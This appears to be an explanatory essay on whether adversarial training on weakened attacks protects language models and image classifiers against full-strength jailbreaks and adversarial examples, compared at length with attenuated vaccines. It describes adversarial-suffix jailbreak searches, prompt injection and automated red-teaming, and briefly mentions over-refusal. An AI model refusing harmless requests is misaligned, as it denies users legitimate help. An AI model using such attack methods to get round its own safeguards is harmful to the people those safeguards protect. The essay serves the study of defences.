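# Vaccination as a model for adversarial training: does practice on weakened attacks protect against full-strength ones?

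## What does it mean to vaccinate a model against attacks?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers create inputs designed to make the model fail, pair each one with the response the model should give, and train the model on the pairs. People often compare this to vaccination because the model is exposed to attacks in training before it faces them in use. A vaccine prepares the immune system with a harmless form or fragment of a pathogen, so by analogy, training a model on weakened attacks might make it resistant to full-strength ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and the answer may vary from case to case because an attack on a model can be weak in several different ways.

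### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Donnellan (2019), writing for the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes a harmless case in which researchers at Google added a barely visible layer of distortion to a picture of a building, and the model labelled it an ostrich.

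Goodfellow and colleagues attributed such failures to the way an image classifier sums small contributions from many pixels. If an attacker shifts each pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error, the shifts add up to a large effect, whereas random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. On a standard set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way.

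A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Most examples involve dangerous requests, but Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, built a harmless one. They trained three language models never to output the word "purple". When asked what colour red and blue make, one model replied that it was a colour intermediate between the two. All three models avoided the word every time on ordinary test questions. The researchers then ran a computer search for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) added to the end of a question. With such a suffix, the same models output "purple" at least 96.5% of the time. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts on which an attack works.

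### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, Δ often contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε. The model f_θ is a function with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is, given the correct label y. To attack the model is to solve the inner maximum, which means finding the most damaging allowed change to one input. E averages that worst-case loss over the data, and training tries to solve the outer minimum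 by looking for the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

The set Δ is part of what security researchers call a threat model, a statement of what attackers may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. A full-strength attack is the strongest one the threat model allows, including an attack designed against the particular defence. The threat model must limit how much an attacker can change the input. Mądry and colleagues point out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can withstand that.

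If the worst-case loss in the formula is close to zero on every input, no allowed attack on those inputs succeeds. But nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so developers run an attack algorithm and use whatever it finds. In each round of training, they take a batch of examples, attack the current model, and adjust its parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked inputs. They then attack again, because inputs that fooled the model before the adjustment may no longer fool it.

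Adversarial training can work well. Mądry and colleagues found that a simple attack cut an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%. A network of the same design trained on attacked digits still got 89.3% right under the strongest attack they tested. But the guarantee depends on how close the training attack comes to the most damaging change allowed. When it falls short, the model practises on something weaker than the formula requires, so every practical version of adversarial training already involves some weakening.

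### Refusals, and a second loss for usefulness

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists adversarial training as the basic defence against jailbreaks, with the same loop of attacking and retraining. What changes is the notion of a correct answer. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the standard objective as a weighted sum of two losses:

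min_θ [ α · L_adv + (1 − α) · L_utility ]

To compute the adversarial loss, L_adv, the developers attach an adversarial suffix to a harmful request and measure −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to a suitable refusal. This quantity is zero when the model is certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely. For the utility loss, L_utility, they measure the same quantity for helpful answers to ordinary requests. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each loss counts.

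The second loss is included because a model could lower the first by refusing everything. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal, and other defences guard against it similarly. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025), for example, mixes ordinary questions and answers into its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did something similar with images in 2014, giving clean and attacked pictures equal weight.

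In adversarial training for images, the attacker tries to raise the same quantity that the trainer tries to lower. In the language-model version, Fu and colleagues' attacker searches for the suffix that makes a particular harmful answer most likely, while the trainer makes a refusal more likely. These aims usually conflict, but the suffix that best produces one chosen answer may not be the one that best prevents a refusal. The search is also harder with language models. A pixel can change by a hundredth of its range, but a token can only be swapped for a different word fragment, so the attacker has to search an enormous number of discrete combinations. The DeepMind document cites security researcher Nicholas Carlini's observation that this leaves it unclear how anyone would even check that a language model had become robust.

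### CSIRO's "vaccine"

Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that networks could be "immunized" against adversarial examples. CSIRO's *Researchers develop vaccine against attacks on machine learning*, a June 2019 announcement about work at Data61, the agency's digital research arm, made the comparison more fully. Richard Nock, who led Data61's machine-learning group, described using "a weak version of an adversary", a small dose of distortion applied to the training images that makes the model more robust. The same announcement also said that the team had built its vaccine from "the worst possible adversarial examples" and that the vaccine could therefore withstand very strong attacks. Donnellan's article repeated both descriptions a week later.

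In an interview with the trade publication Computerworld that appears in CIO's *'Vaccine' for machine learning models developed by CSIRO's Data61*, Nock explained the idea with a classifier that tells apples from pears. The researchers distort the apples slightly to look more like pears, and a classifier that learns from these harder pictures becomes more robust. He said the difficulty was finding "the proper thing to put in the syringe".

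The kind of distortion in a model's vaccine matters, as an older experiment shows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with worst-case changes and two others on digits with random noise of the same size. Under attack, the network with adversarial training misclassified 17.9% of images. The two trained on noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, about as many as a network with no protection.

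The paper behind the announcement is *Monge blunts Bayes* (Cranko, Menon and colleagues, 2018), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019. It uses "weak" to mean "severely budgeted", so the adversary may change each image only a little. Within that budget, the adversary makes the most harmful change it can find by moving the two classes of image as close together as possible. The attack is weak in size but close to worst-case in direction, which is what Goodfellow and colleagues meant by small but worst-case. The conclusion CSIRO draws with "therefore" does not follow, because the worst change available on a small budget may be a poor guide to the worst change available on a large one.

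The paper's experiments cannot settle that point, because Cranko and colleagues, who call them toy experiments, did not design them to. One uses artificial one-dimensional data. The other uses a simple statistical classifier and 100 images each of the handwritten digits 1 and 3, each eight pixels by eight. Cranko and colleagues set the adversary's budget at four levels, from 15% to 60% of the distance between the average 1 and the average 3. At each level they compared a classifier trained on clean digits with one trained on attacked digits, scoring both by log loss, where lower is better. Training on attacked digits cut the loss under attack from 0.11 to 0.02 at the smallest budget and from 0.25 to 0.12 at the next, but raised it from 0.74 to 0.96 at the largest.

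Each comparison used the same attack strength in training and testing. No classifier trained on a weak adversary and then faced a stronger one, which is the test that the vaccine comparison calls for. The paper emphasizes a different benefit, which is that classifiers trained against an adversary with a small budget did better on unattacked digits. Their loss on those digits fell from 0.03 to 0.00 at the two smaller budgets. At the largest budget that benefit disappeared too, and the loss rose to 0.20.

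Most of the paper is a theory of how an adversary beats a learner. Cranko and colleagues count a learner as defeated when it does little better than a predictor that ignores its input, and they prove conditions under which an adversary on a limited budget can defeat it. One theorem shows that a strong adversary can easily be built by applying a weak one repeatedly. If a weak adversary can shrink the distance between two classes only by a small fraction η, applying it J times in a row leaves at most (1 − η)^J of the original distance. With η = 0.1, seven applications leave less than half. The theorem covers one family of classifiers, known as kernel methods, and it offers little reassurance to a defender who has prepared only for the weak adversary.

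So "a weak version of an adversary" describes what helped in these experiments better than "the worst possible adversarial examples" does, provided "weak" refers to the size of the change. The second phrase is accurate only with "within a small budget" added. The paper has no experimental support for the claim about very strong attacks, and its result at the largest budget suggests the opposite. CIO reported that Nock's team hoped to test the method on far larger datasets.

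Later researchers have applied the language of vaccines to methods less similar to adversarial training. *Test-Time Immunization* treats jailbreaks as pathogens, but its system detects them while the model is in use and then trains on them, which is closer to recovering from an infection than to being vaccinated. The AI company Anthropic called one of its methods "loosely analogous" to a vaccine. During training, its researchers push the model's internal state towards an unwanted trait so that the model does not acquire the trait from its data. "Model immunization" usually means protecting a released model against people who would retrain it for harmful purposes.

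### Four ways to weaken an attack

The CSIRO case shows how much confusion the word "weak" can cause. An attack may be weak because the attacker searched only briefly or could change little, because the attack lacks some ingredients of a real one, or because it only imitates an attack's effect inside the model instead of being an input.

Search effort is the amount of computation that goes into finding an attack within given limits. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, for instance, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel whether making it lighter or darker would hurt, and moves each pixel by the full allowance ε in the harmful direction:

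x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used, takes many small steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the image back into the allowed set if it has left. Both attacks have the same size limit and differ only in how thoroughly they search for the worst case.

Attack size is how much of the input the attacker may change. For an image this is the radius ε, and for a prompt it can be the number of added tokens. Fu and colleagues trained language models on suffixes of 20 tokens and tested them on suffixes of up to 120. They searched for the short suffixes with the same algorithm that attackers use, so the training attacks were small but still carefully chosen.

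Weakening by components means training a model on some parts of real attacks in the hope that the protection extends to new combinations. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas et al. (2026) extracted recurring techniques, which they call skill primitives, from earlier jailbreaks and trained models on many combinations of them. They assume that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills. An attack that relies on a skill missing from the collection would test that assumption.

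Developers can simulate an attack without an adversarial prompt by disturbing the numbers inside a model. In latent adversarial training, which the DeepMind document describes, they search for harmful disturbances to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. In a related approach, they disturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. These numbers vary smoothly, so searching over them takes much less computation than searching over words. "Weakened" is a loose term here, since the disturbances may push the model into states that no real text would produce and miss some that real text does produce. *MixAT* (2025) reports that models trained in these ways stay vulnerable to stronger attacks made of actual tokens.

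| What the developer reduces | Example of a training attack | Stronger attack it stands in for | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search effort | One gradient step on an image | Many steps, restarted from several random points | Mądry and colleagues |
| Size | A 20-token suffix | A 120-token suffix | Fu and colleagues |
| Components | Combinations of skills from known jailbreaks | A new jailbreak, perhaps with an unfamiliar skill | Dabas et al. |
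| Realism (simulation) | A disturbance of the model's activations | A written prompt that causes the same failure | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |

The four kinds of weakening can vary separately. CSIRO's adversary used small perturbations but searched hard for them, while a single gradient step with a large ε produces a large perturbation with almost no search. Developers can also combine kinds, as the *MixAT* method does by perturbing the embeddings of real adversarial prompts. We can therefore infer little about the other kinds from a result about one, and the phrase "trained on weak attacks" is too vague unless the kind of weakening is specified.

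### Why developers weaken attacks

Vaccine makers weaken a pathogen because at full strength it could kill the patient. Adversarial training doesn't have this constraint. If a round of training ruins a model, the developers can restore a saved copy, so they can expose the model to the worst attack they know as many times as they like. A successful jailbreak also harms the people affected by what the model then does, rather than the model itself. Developers who weaken their training attacks do so for other reasons, most often to reduce cost.

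Each step of a gradient attack requires a separate gradient computation through the whole network. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per image when they trained on small colour photographs, so they needed roughly eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. The problem is worse for language models. Fu and colleagues note that searching for adversarial tokens takes a great deal of memory and time, and more of both as the suffix gets longer, so they asked whether short suffixes would be enough. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, likewise give the heavy computation as the motive for methods that replace tokens with continuous disturbances. *MixAT* calls training on concrete adversarial prompts impractical for large models.

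Using full-strength attacks throughout training also requires longer searches as the model's defence improves. In the "purple" experiment, Kim and colleagues needed 100 search steps to find a working 20-token suffix against one undefended model. After they trained that model to avoid the word, they needed more than 500 steps and a suffix of at least 100 tokens.

Another reason to weaken the attacks is to keep training stable. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against their strong, many-step attack, the networks learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. A network too small to do better can fall back on giving one answer to everything, much as a language model can fall back on refusing every request. The results on digit images in *Monge blunts Bayes* hint at a similar problem, since training at the largest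 attack budget hurt performance on clean and attacked images alike. A weaker attack leaves the model something it can still learn. Mądry and colleagues' remedy was a larger network, so this reason may matter less for large models.

Finally, developers often do not have the real attacks. People who find a good jailbreak may keep it to themselves, and many attacks appear only after a model's release, so the developer has to train against a stand-in and hope that it is close enough. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) identifies the gap between the simulated attacker and the actual one as a critical weakness of defences against harmful retraining, but the problem is not limited to that setting. Money and larger networks do not solve it, because developers still cannot predict which attacks other people will invent.

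Where cost is the only obstacle to training on strong attacks, companies that can afford it have started to do so. In December 2025, OpenAI adversarially trained the model behind its web-browsing agent, Atlas, after the company's automated testing found a new class of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a further step, in which the company trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack its other models and then used it in the adversarial training of GPT-5.6. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red sends a prompt to a target model, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt, dropping the attacks that fail and developing the ones that work. Its attacks are far from weakened in the effort spent searching for them, but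 GPT-Red is still a substitute for human attackers, who may try things that it never does.

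## How well do weakened vaccines protect against full-strength disease?

A vaccine is also a substitute for the real attacker, and a weakened one can work very well. The first vaccine replaced variolation, a riskier practice in which people scratched material from smallpox scabs into the skin to protect against the disease. According to *A guide to vaccinology* (Pollard and Bijker, 2020), variolation did seem to protect people, but some developed smallpox from it and died. In 1798 the English physician Edward Jenner described how he had instead scratched material from a milkmaid's sores of cowpox, a mild relative of smallpox, into the skin of an eight-year-old boy. He later gave the boy a challenge, meaning a deliberate exposure to smallpox, and the cowpox appeared to have protected him. In 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the world free of naturally occurring smallpox.

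Other weakened vaccines have protected less well, and at least one made the disease worse. The difference depends largely on which parts of the pathogen survive the weakening.

### What vaccine makers remove and what they keep

The immune system recognises a pathogen by its antigens, which are mostly proteins or sugars. A vaccine has to contain some of these antigens, or get the body to make them, without causing the disease.

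A live attenuated vaccine contains a pathogen that can still multiply but has lost most of its ability to cause disease. In *Chapter 1* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's vaccine handbook, Wodi and Morelli (2021) trace today's measles vaccine to a virus from a child who had measles in 1954. Researchers grew that virus in one laboratory culture after another for almost ten years before it was weak enough to use.

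The virus in the live influenza vaccine multiplies well at 33°C, the temperature of the nose, but poorly at 37°C, the temperature of the lungs. Smith, Rodriguez and colleagues (2020), in *A Live Attenuated Influenza Vaccine Elicits Enhanced Heterologous Protection*, produced this temperature sensitivity in a 2009 pandemic strain with just four changes to its proteins, none of them in the surface proteins that antibodies attack. Choosing the changes took some care, because the mutations from the American version of the vaccine had weakened the same strain only tenfold in mice.

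A live vaccine must multiply enough to provoke a strong immune response but not enough to make people ill. Pollard and Bijker give the oral typhoid vaccine as an example of putting safety ahead of a strong response, since it needs several doses and its protection is fairly short-lived. The measles vaccine comes closer to causing illness. About 5% of children develop a rash after it, and up to 15% develop a fever.

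Manufacturers make killed, or inactivated, vaccines by using heat or chemicals to stop the pathogen from multiplying at all. The dead particles can still carry antigens, but the body responds mostly with antibodies, the proteins that bind to antigens. This response usually takes several doses to build up and fades sooner than the response to a live vaccine.

Subunit vaccines contain only selected antigens. The hepatitis B vaccine contains a single viral surface protein, which manufacturers make using yeast. A toxin released by bacteria causes tetanus, so the vaccine contains a chemically disabled form of that toxin. Newer mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make an antigen, rather than the antigen itself.

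According to Wodi and Morelli, the immune response is generally better the more closely a vaccine resembles the pathogen. They note hepatitis B as an exception, because the immune system recognises the virus's surface protein so easily that the protein alone gives adequate protection.

### How the immune system prepares

After an injection, dendritic cells take up the vaccine's antigens and carry them to the nearest lymph node. They do this only if something signals danger, so manufacturers often add a chemical called an adjuvant to killed and subunit vaccines. In the lymph node, the cells display fragments of the antigens on their surface. Each T cell has a receptor that fits only certain fragments, and the few T cells that match become active.

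B cells have receptors too, and each receptor is a version of the antibody that the cell could later release. A B cell that binds the antigen takes it in and displays fragments of it. Helper T cells that match those fragments then give the B cell the signals it needs to multiply.

Many of these B cells gather in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph node where antibodies improve by mutation and selection. *Germinal Center Selection and Plasma Cell Differentiation* (Sprumont and Bannard, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about a day. As the B cells divide, an enzyme introduces random mutations into their antibody genes, so that roughly two in three daughter cells carry at least one. Only 1–2% of mutations improve binding, while about 15% weaken it and about 30% damage the receptor. Cells with badly damaged receptors soon die. The others compete for help from T cells, and those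 that have captured more antigen tend to get more help and divide more. Within one or two weeks, the cells often bind the antigen tens or hundreds of times more tightly.

The quality of the final antibodies does not depend on how dangerous the vaccine was. The body searches for better antibodies itself, and a harmless antigen can drive that search if it has the right shape and stays available for long enough.

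Germinal centres produce plasma cells, which release antibodies, and memory B cells, which release none until they meet the antigen again. Some plasma cells settle in the bone marrow and keep releasing antibodies for decades. Experiments in mice that Szuster-Ciesielska (2026) reviews in *Immune Imprinting Across Respiratory Virus Infection, Vaccination, and Passive Immunization* suggest that most memory B cells leave the germinal centre early, with few mutations, and can recognise a fairly wide range of variants. The long-lived plasma cells leave later and are more specialised for the original antigen.

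If enough antibody is still circulating when the real pathogen arrives, it can block the infection at once. If not, memory B cells need three or four days to bring antibody levels back up. That is fast enough for hepatitis B, which takes six weeks to six months to cause symptoms, so vaccinated people usually remain protected after their antibodies have faded. The same delay may be too long for bacteria that can cause severe illness within hours or days of infection.

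Killer T cells, another group of T cells, destroy infected cells. They can respond to proteins from inside a virus as well as from its surface, because infected cells display fragments of both. Live vaccines tend to produce a stronger killer T cell response because they infect cells. Pollard and Bijker write that antibodies are mainly responsible for preventing infection, while killer T cells control and clear it.

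### Why protection can reach full virulence

An antibody that stops a virus from entering cells works regardless of how severe a disease the virus can cause. So if weakening the virus leaves the relevant antigens unchanged, the immune response to the weakened form also prepares the body for the full-strength virus.

Smith and colleagues vaccinated mice with their weakened 2009 influenza virus and, three weeks later, gave them the original virus at 100 times the dose that kills half of unvaccinated mice. Every mouse that had received at least 1,000 infectious units of the vaccine survived without losing weight, and the researchers detected none of the original virus in their lungs or noses. The vaccine virus began killing mice only at a dose of a million units.

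However, keeping the antigens is not always enough. *A live-attenuated pneumococcal vaccine elicits CD4+ T-cell dependent class switching* (Rosch, Iverson and colleagues, 2013) describes vaccines made from weakened pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes ear infections and pneumonia. Earlier researchers had weakened it by deleting the proteins that make it virulent, but several of those proteins are also important antigens. Rosch and colleagues instead deleted genes that help the bacterium cope with conditions inside the body. They made two strains this way from the same parent, and both still produced the three main antigens the team checked.

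One strain survived in the noses of mice for up to seven days and protected them well. It even worked against a different serotype (a variety with a different outer coating), reducing the share of mice with ear infections from 50% to 5%. The other strain disappeared from the nose within a day and, like heat-killed bacteria, gave no significant protection. The obvious explanation is that the immune system needs longer exposure to the antigens, but the successful strain also produced more of two antigens than its parent did, which may also have helped.

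Weakening a pathogen can make it harmless while preserving the features the immune system needs to learn, but it can also remove some of those features. Likewise, weakened attacks used in adversarial training need to keep whatever makes the strong ones work. Biologists can often identify the relevant protein in a virus, but developers rarely know as much about a jailbreak.

### How far protection spreads

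Influenza is useful for studying breadth of protection because some of its strains are more closely related than others. Subtypes such as H1N1 and H3N2 are named after two surface proteins, haemagglutinin (H) and neuraminidase (N). The strongest antibody responses are to the head of haemagglutinin, which differs greatly between H1 and H3, while the proteins inside the virus differ much less.

Marriott, Gooch and colleagues (2021), in *Severity of heterosubtypic influenza virus infection in ferrets*, gave ferrets one dose of a live vaccine against H1N1 alone. Four weeks later they infected six of the vaccinated ferrets with ordinary H1N1 and six with ordinary H3N2. Six unvaccinated ferrets also received H3N2. The vaccinated animals that received H1N1 had no symptoms and no detectable virus. (There was no unvaccinated H1N1 group, so the researchers relied on earlier experiments for that comparison.)

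Protection against H3N2 was only partial. The virus reached about the same peak in vaccinated and unvaccinated ferrets, but the vaccinated ones shed it for an average of 3.8 days instead of 7.0. They also had less fever and lost less weight, though they sneezed and rested about as much as the unvaccinated ones.

None of the vaccinated ferrets had antibodies that could neutralise H3N2, but their T cells reacted to the virus even before the animals were exposed to it. Marriott and colleagues think these cells explain the faster recovery. This is consistent with killer T cells being able to act only after an infection has started. However, the experiment shows only a correlation, because the researchers did not remove the T cells to test whether the protection disappeared.

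Smith and colleagues made two live vaccines with the same surface proteins, which came from a 1934 strain and produced no useful antibodies against the 2009 virus. The internal proteins matched the 2009 virus in one vaccine but not in the other. Only five mice per group were followed for survival after the lowest vaccine dose and a challenge of 100 lethal doses. All five given the matching vaccine survived, while four of the five given the mismatched one died. Blood serum from mice given the matching vaccine contained antibodies but no T cells, and it did not protect other mice. When the researchers removed both main types of T cell from vaccinated mice, protection weakened and some of the mice died.

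Sarawar, Gabaglia and colleagues (2022) got almost the opposite result in another mouse experiment, reported in *Longevity and Mechanism of Heterosubtypic Protection Induced by M2SR*. They used a vaccine virus that can infect a cell but cannot produce infectious offspring. Their H1N1 vaccine protected mice against lethal H3N2 even when the mice had no T cells at the time of the challenge, but it did not protect mice that lacked B cells. The researchers suspect that the protection came from antibodies to proteins that the two subtypes share. Some of the researchers worked for FluGen, the company developing the vaccine. The two teams used different vaccines and different challenge viruses, so both may be right about their own experiments, and broad protection against influenza may not have a single mechanism.

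Results in people are less impressive. Smith and colleagues note that live influenza vaccines have on average worked no better than inactivated ones in adults, even in years when the vaccines' surface proteins poorly matched those of circulating viruses and T cells should have given the live vaccine an advantage. They suggest that the live vaccine's internal proteins, which come from a strain isolated in 1960, may be too old. Sarawar and colleagues cite a trial in which volunteers were deliberately exposed to an H3N2 strain very different from the one in the single-cycle vaccine. Among vaccinated people with a particular immune response, 38% became infected, compared with 71% of the placebo group. That comparison leaves out vaccinated people who responded poorly, and the result was of borderline statistical significance.

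A much smaller change in a virus can also reduce a vaccine's protection. Japanese encephalitis virus has five genotypes, or genetic families. As of 2019, every licensed vaccine came from genotype III, although genotype I had replaced it as the main type in many Asian countries. In *Partial cross-protection between Japanese encephalitis virus genotype I and III in mice*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2019) vaccinated groups of ten mice with a live vaccine or one of two inactivated ones, each at three doses. They then gave the mice 20 times the dose of virus that kills half of unprotected mice.

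| Vaccine | Challenge virus | Survival, high dose | Medium dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, genotype III | Genotype III | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Live, genotype III | Genotype I | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Inactivated, genotype III | Genotype III | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inactivated, genotype III | Genotype I | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Inactivated, genotype I | Genotype I | 100% | 100% | 100% |
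| Inactivated, genotype I | Genotype III | 90% | 80% | 50% |

When Wei and colleagues gave the live genotype III vaccine to 40 pigs, all 40 developed enough antibody to count as positive against the vaccine strain, 35 against another genotype III strain, and only 19 against a genotype I strain. Yet the strains in the study differed consistently between the two genotypes at only four positions in the main surface protein.

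Each group had ten mice, so one animal changes the result by ten percentage points, and the smaller gaps in the table may mean little. The pattern for the inactivated vaccines is still informative. A low dose looked as good as a high one against the vaccine's own genotype, and proved inferior only when the researchers tested it against the other genotype.

### How long protection lasts

Protection can fail over time because the vaccinated person's immunity fades or because the pathogen changes until existing immunity no longer matches it. Influenza viruses change this way through antigenic drift, the gradual accumulation of mutations in their surface proteins, so manufacturers update the vaccine each year.

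The yellow fever vaccine, a live attenuated virus, gives some of the longest-lasting protection of any vaccine. In 2013 the WHO announced that one dose was enough for life. It knew of only 12 cases of yellow fever in vaccinated people, after about 600 million doses since the 1930s. Some cases will have gone unreported, but the true number would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

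By contrast, the newer whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine protects for less time than the one it replaced. From the 1990s, many richer countries switched from a vaccine of whole killed bacteria to an acellular one, which contains a few purified proteins and causes fewer side effects. Klein, Bartlett and colleagues (2016), in *Waning Tdap Effectiveness in Adolescents*, studied Californian teenagers who had received only acellular vaccines. A booster reduced their risk of whooping cough by 69% in the first year, but by only 9% after four years or more. Fading immunity explains the drop better than a change in the bacteria, because the study compared teenagers who faced the same outbreaks at different times since their boosters.

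Animal experiments can separate the two causes completely. Sarawar and colleagues vaccinated mice and challenged them at different times with an unchanged strain of H1N1. The single-cycle vaccine protected for more than a year and an inactivated vaccine for less than 27 weeks. At 40 weeks, mice given the inactivated vaccine still had antibodies that bound to the virus but had lost those that stop it from attaching to cells. The single-cycle vaccine's protection against the more distant H3N2 was shorter than against H1N1, and was clear at 27 weeks, doubtful at 40 and gone at 60.

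Covid-19 vaccines have had both problems. Antibody levels fell by up to about 70% within six months of the second mRNA dose, according to *Dynamics of Circulating Follicular Helper and Regulatory T‐Cell Memory* (2026), while memory B cells and T cells were fairly stable. *Circulating plasma cells* (2025) describes a possible reason. In a study of people 2.5 to 33 months after mRNA vaccination, plasma cells against influenza and tetanus were common in the long-lived population, but those against the coronavirus were mostly outside it. The virus was also changing, and manufacturers have updated the vaccine roughly once a year since 2022. A fall in protection in the general population could therefore come from declining antibodies, changes in the virus, or both.

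The form of the antigen and the age of the recipient also affect how long protection lasts. Vaccines made from the plain sugars on a bacterium's coat produce no memory B cells and protect even adults for only two or three years. Attaching the same sugars to a protein brings helper T cells into the response, and the body forms immune memory. Pollard and Bijker report that only 41% of infants given two doses of one of these protein-linked vaccines, against group C meningococcus, still had protective antibody levels seven months later.

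Language models face a version of both problems, since developers may retrain a model and attackers may change their prompts. The immune system, however, has memory cells that preserve its response to past infections and vaccines.

### When the first exposure shapes later ones

The first version of a pathogen that a person encounters can affect their response to later versions. Szuster-Ciesielska uses "immune imprinting" to mean a lasting preference for the first antigen. She distinguishes this from ordinary cross-reactive memory, which can protect against a related strain without favouring the first one.

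The preference arises because memory B cells respond faster than new B cells that might fit the changed strain better. Existing antibodies also attach to the familiar parts of the new antigen and cover them. This can help B cells that recognise the uncovered parts, because they then have less competition. Whether old immunity narrows or broadens the new response depends partly on which parts the old antibodies cover.

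Szuster-Ciesielska writes that in people first vaccinated against the original Covid-19 virus, boosters based on that virus or on early variants mostly reactivated existing families of B cells. A booster based only on the Omicron variant produced new B cells that recognised Omicron's own features, but these were rare. A second exposure to Omicron produced more of them and reduced the immune response's bias towards the original virus.

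Childhood influenza may affect immunity for life. About 80% of known human cases of H5N1 bird flu were in people under 35, whereas the average age of people with H7N9 bird flu was 55. *Birth imprinting effects on the antibody responses of H7N9 patients* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People born before 1968 were probably first exposed to H1 or H2 influenza, which are in the same broad group as H5. People born later were more likely to be exposed first to H3, which is in the same group as H7. Each generation may therefore have some protection against the bird flu that resembles its first influenza. The age difference could also have other causes, such as which age groups handle infected birds.

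Researchers disagree about how much of a problem imprinting is. An older name for one form of it is "original antigenic sin". Pollard and Bijker warn that a vaccine containing a single strain might leave people less able to respond to others. Szuster-Ciesielska thinks the effect is neither always harmful nor irreversible. Linderman and Hensley (2016), in *Antibodies with 'Original Antigenic Sin' Properties Are Valuable Components of Secondary Immune Responses*, exposed mice to two H1N1 strains in turn. Many of the resulting antibodies bound strongly to the first strain and only weakly to the second, but Linderman and Hensley still considered them a valuable part of the response. *Childhood immune imprinting to influenza A shapes birth year-specific risk* (2019), however, raises the possibility that strong protection against early strains reduces protection against later ones. The bird flu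 data suggest that old immune memory can help, but they cannot show that a preference for the first strain is better than the same memory without the preference.

### Can a large enough dose overcome protection?

The dose of a pathogen is separate from its virulence, since even a full-strength pathogen can arrive in small numbers. Many vaccinated animals survive very large doses. Vaccinated mice survived 100 times the dose that would kill half of an unvaccinated group in experiments by Smith and colleagues, and 40 times that dose in experiments by Sarawar and colleagues. But each team tested its vaccinated mice at only one dose, so these results do not show how large a dose would overcome the protection.

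Experiments with typhoid in human volunteers suggest that a large enough dose can overcome a vaccine's protection. *Typhoid Fever* (Hornick, Greisman and colleagues, 1970) reported that killed vaccines gave substantial protection to volunteers who swallowed about 100,000 bacteria but did not protect those who swallowed ten million. A larger dose gives the infection a head start, so a memory response that takes days to build may come too late.

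Pollard and Bijker caution that the dose and conditions in human challenge studies may not resemble natural infection. A vaccine that fails against a huge laboratory dose could still work in daily life, where most exposures are smaller. Someone attacking a language model, however, can choose the largest attack that the threat model allows.

### When vaccines do harm

A weakened live virus can mutate back into a dangerous one. Wodi and Morelli say this is known to have happened only with the oral polio vaccine, which the United States no longer uses. The vaccine virus can pass from person to person, and where too few people are immune, it has occasionally spread long enough to regain the ability to cause paralysis.

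A 1960s vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants, did harm in a different way. It contained formalin-inactivated virus. *Pre-fusion F is absent on the surface of formalin-inactivated respiratory syncytial virus* (Killikelly, Kanekiyo and Graham, 2016) describes one trial in which 31 infants received it. Twenty later caught RSV, and 16 of those needed hospital treatment. Two of the vaccinated children died. In the control groups, 21 of 40 infants caught the virus and only one went to hospital. In another trial, according to *Respiratory syncytial virus* (2025), 69% of vaccinated children developed pneumonia, compared with 9% of controls.

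The vaccine had produced plenty of antibodies, but they were poor at stopping the virus. Killikelly and colleagues found a likely reason when they repeated the old manufacturing process. RSV fuses with human cells using a surface protein called F, which permanently changes shape as it does so. The antibodies that best neutralise the virus recognise the shape F has before fusion. After 72 hours at about body temperature, the length of the original process, almost none of the F protein on the virus still had that shape. Heat contributed more to this change than formalin did. The infants' immune systems had in effect prepared for the shape F has after fusion.

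Weak antibodies explain why the vaccine failed to protect, but only partly why it made the illness worse. In the lungs of vaccinated children, antibodies formed clumps with the virus, and these set off damaging inflammation. The vaccine also seems to have primed helper T cells for an allergy-like response. *All Eyes on the Prefusion-Stabilized F Construct* (2024) notes that researchers still do not understand the complete mechanism. Children who had already been exposed to live RSV did not have the reaction.

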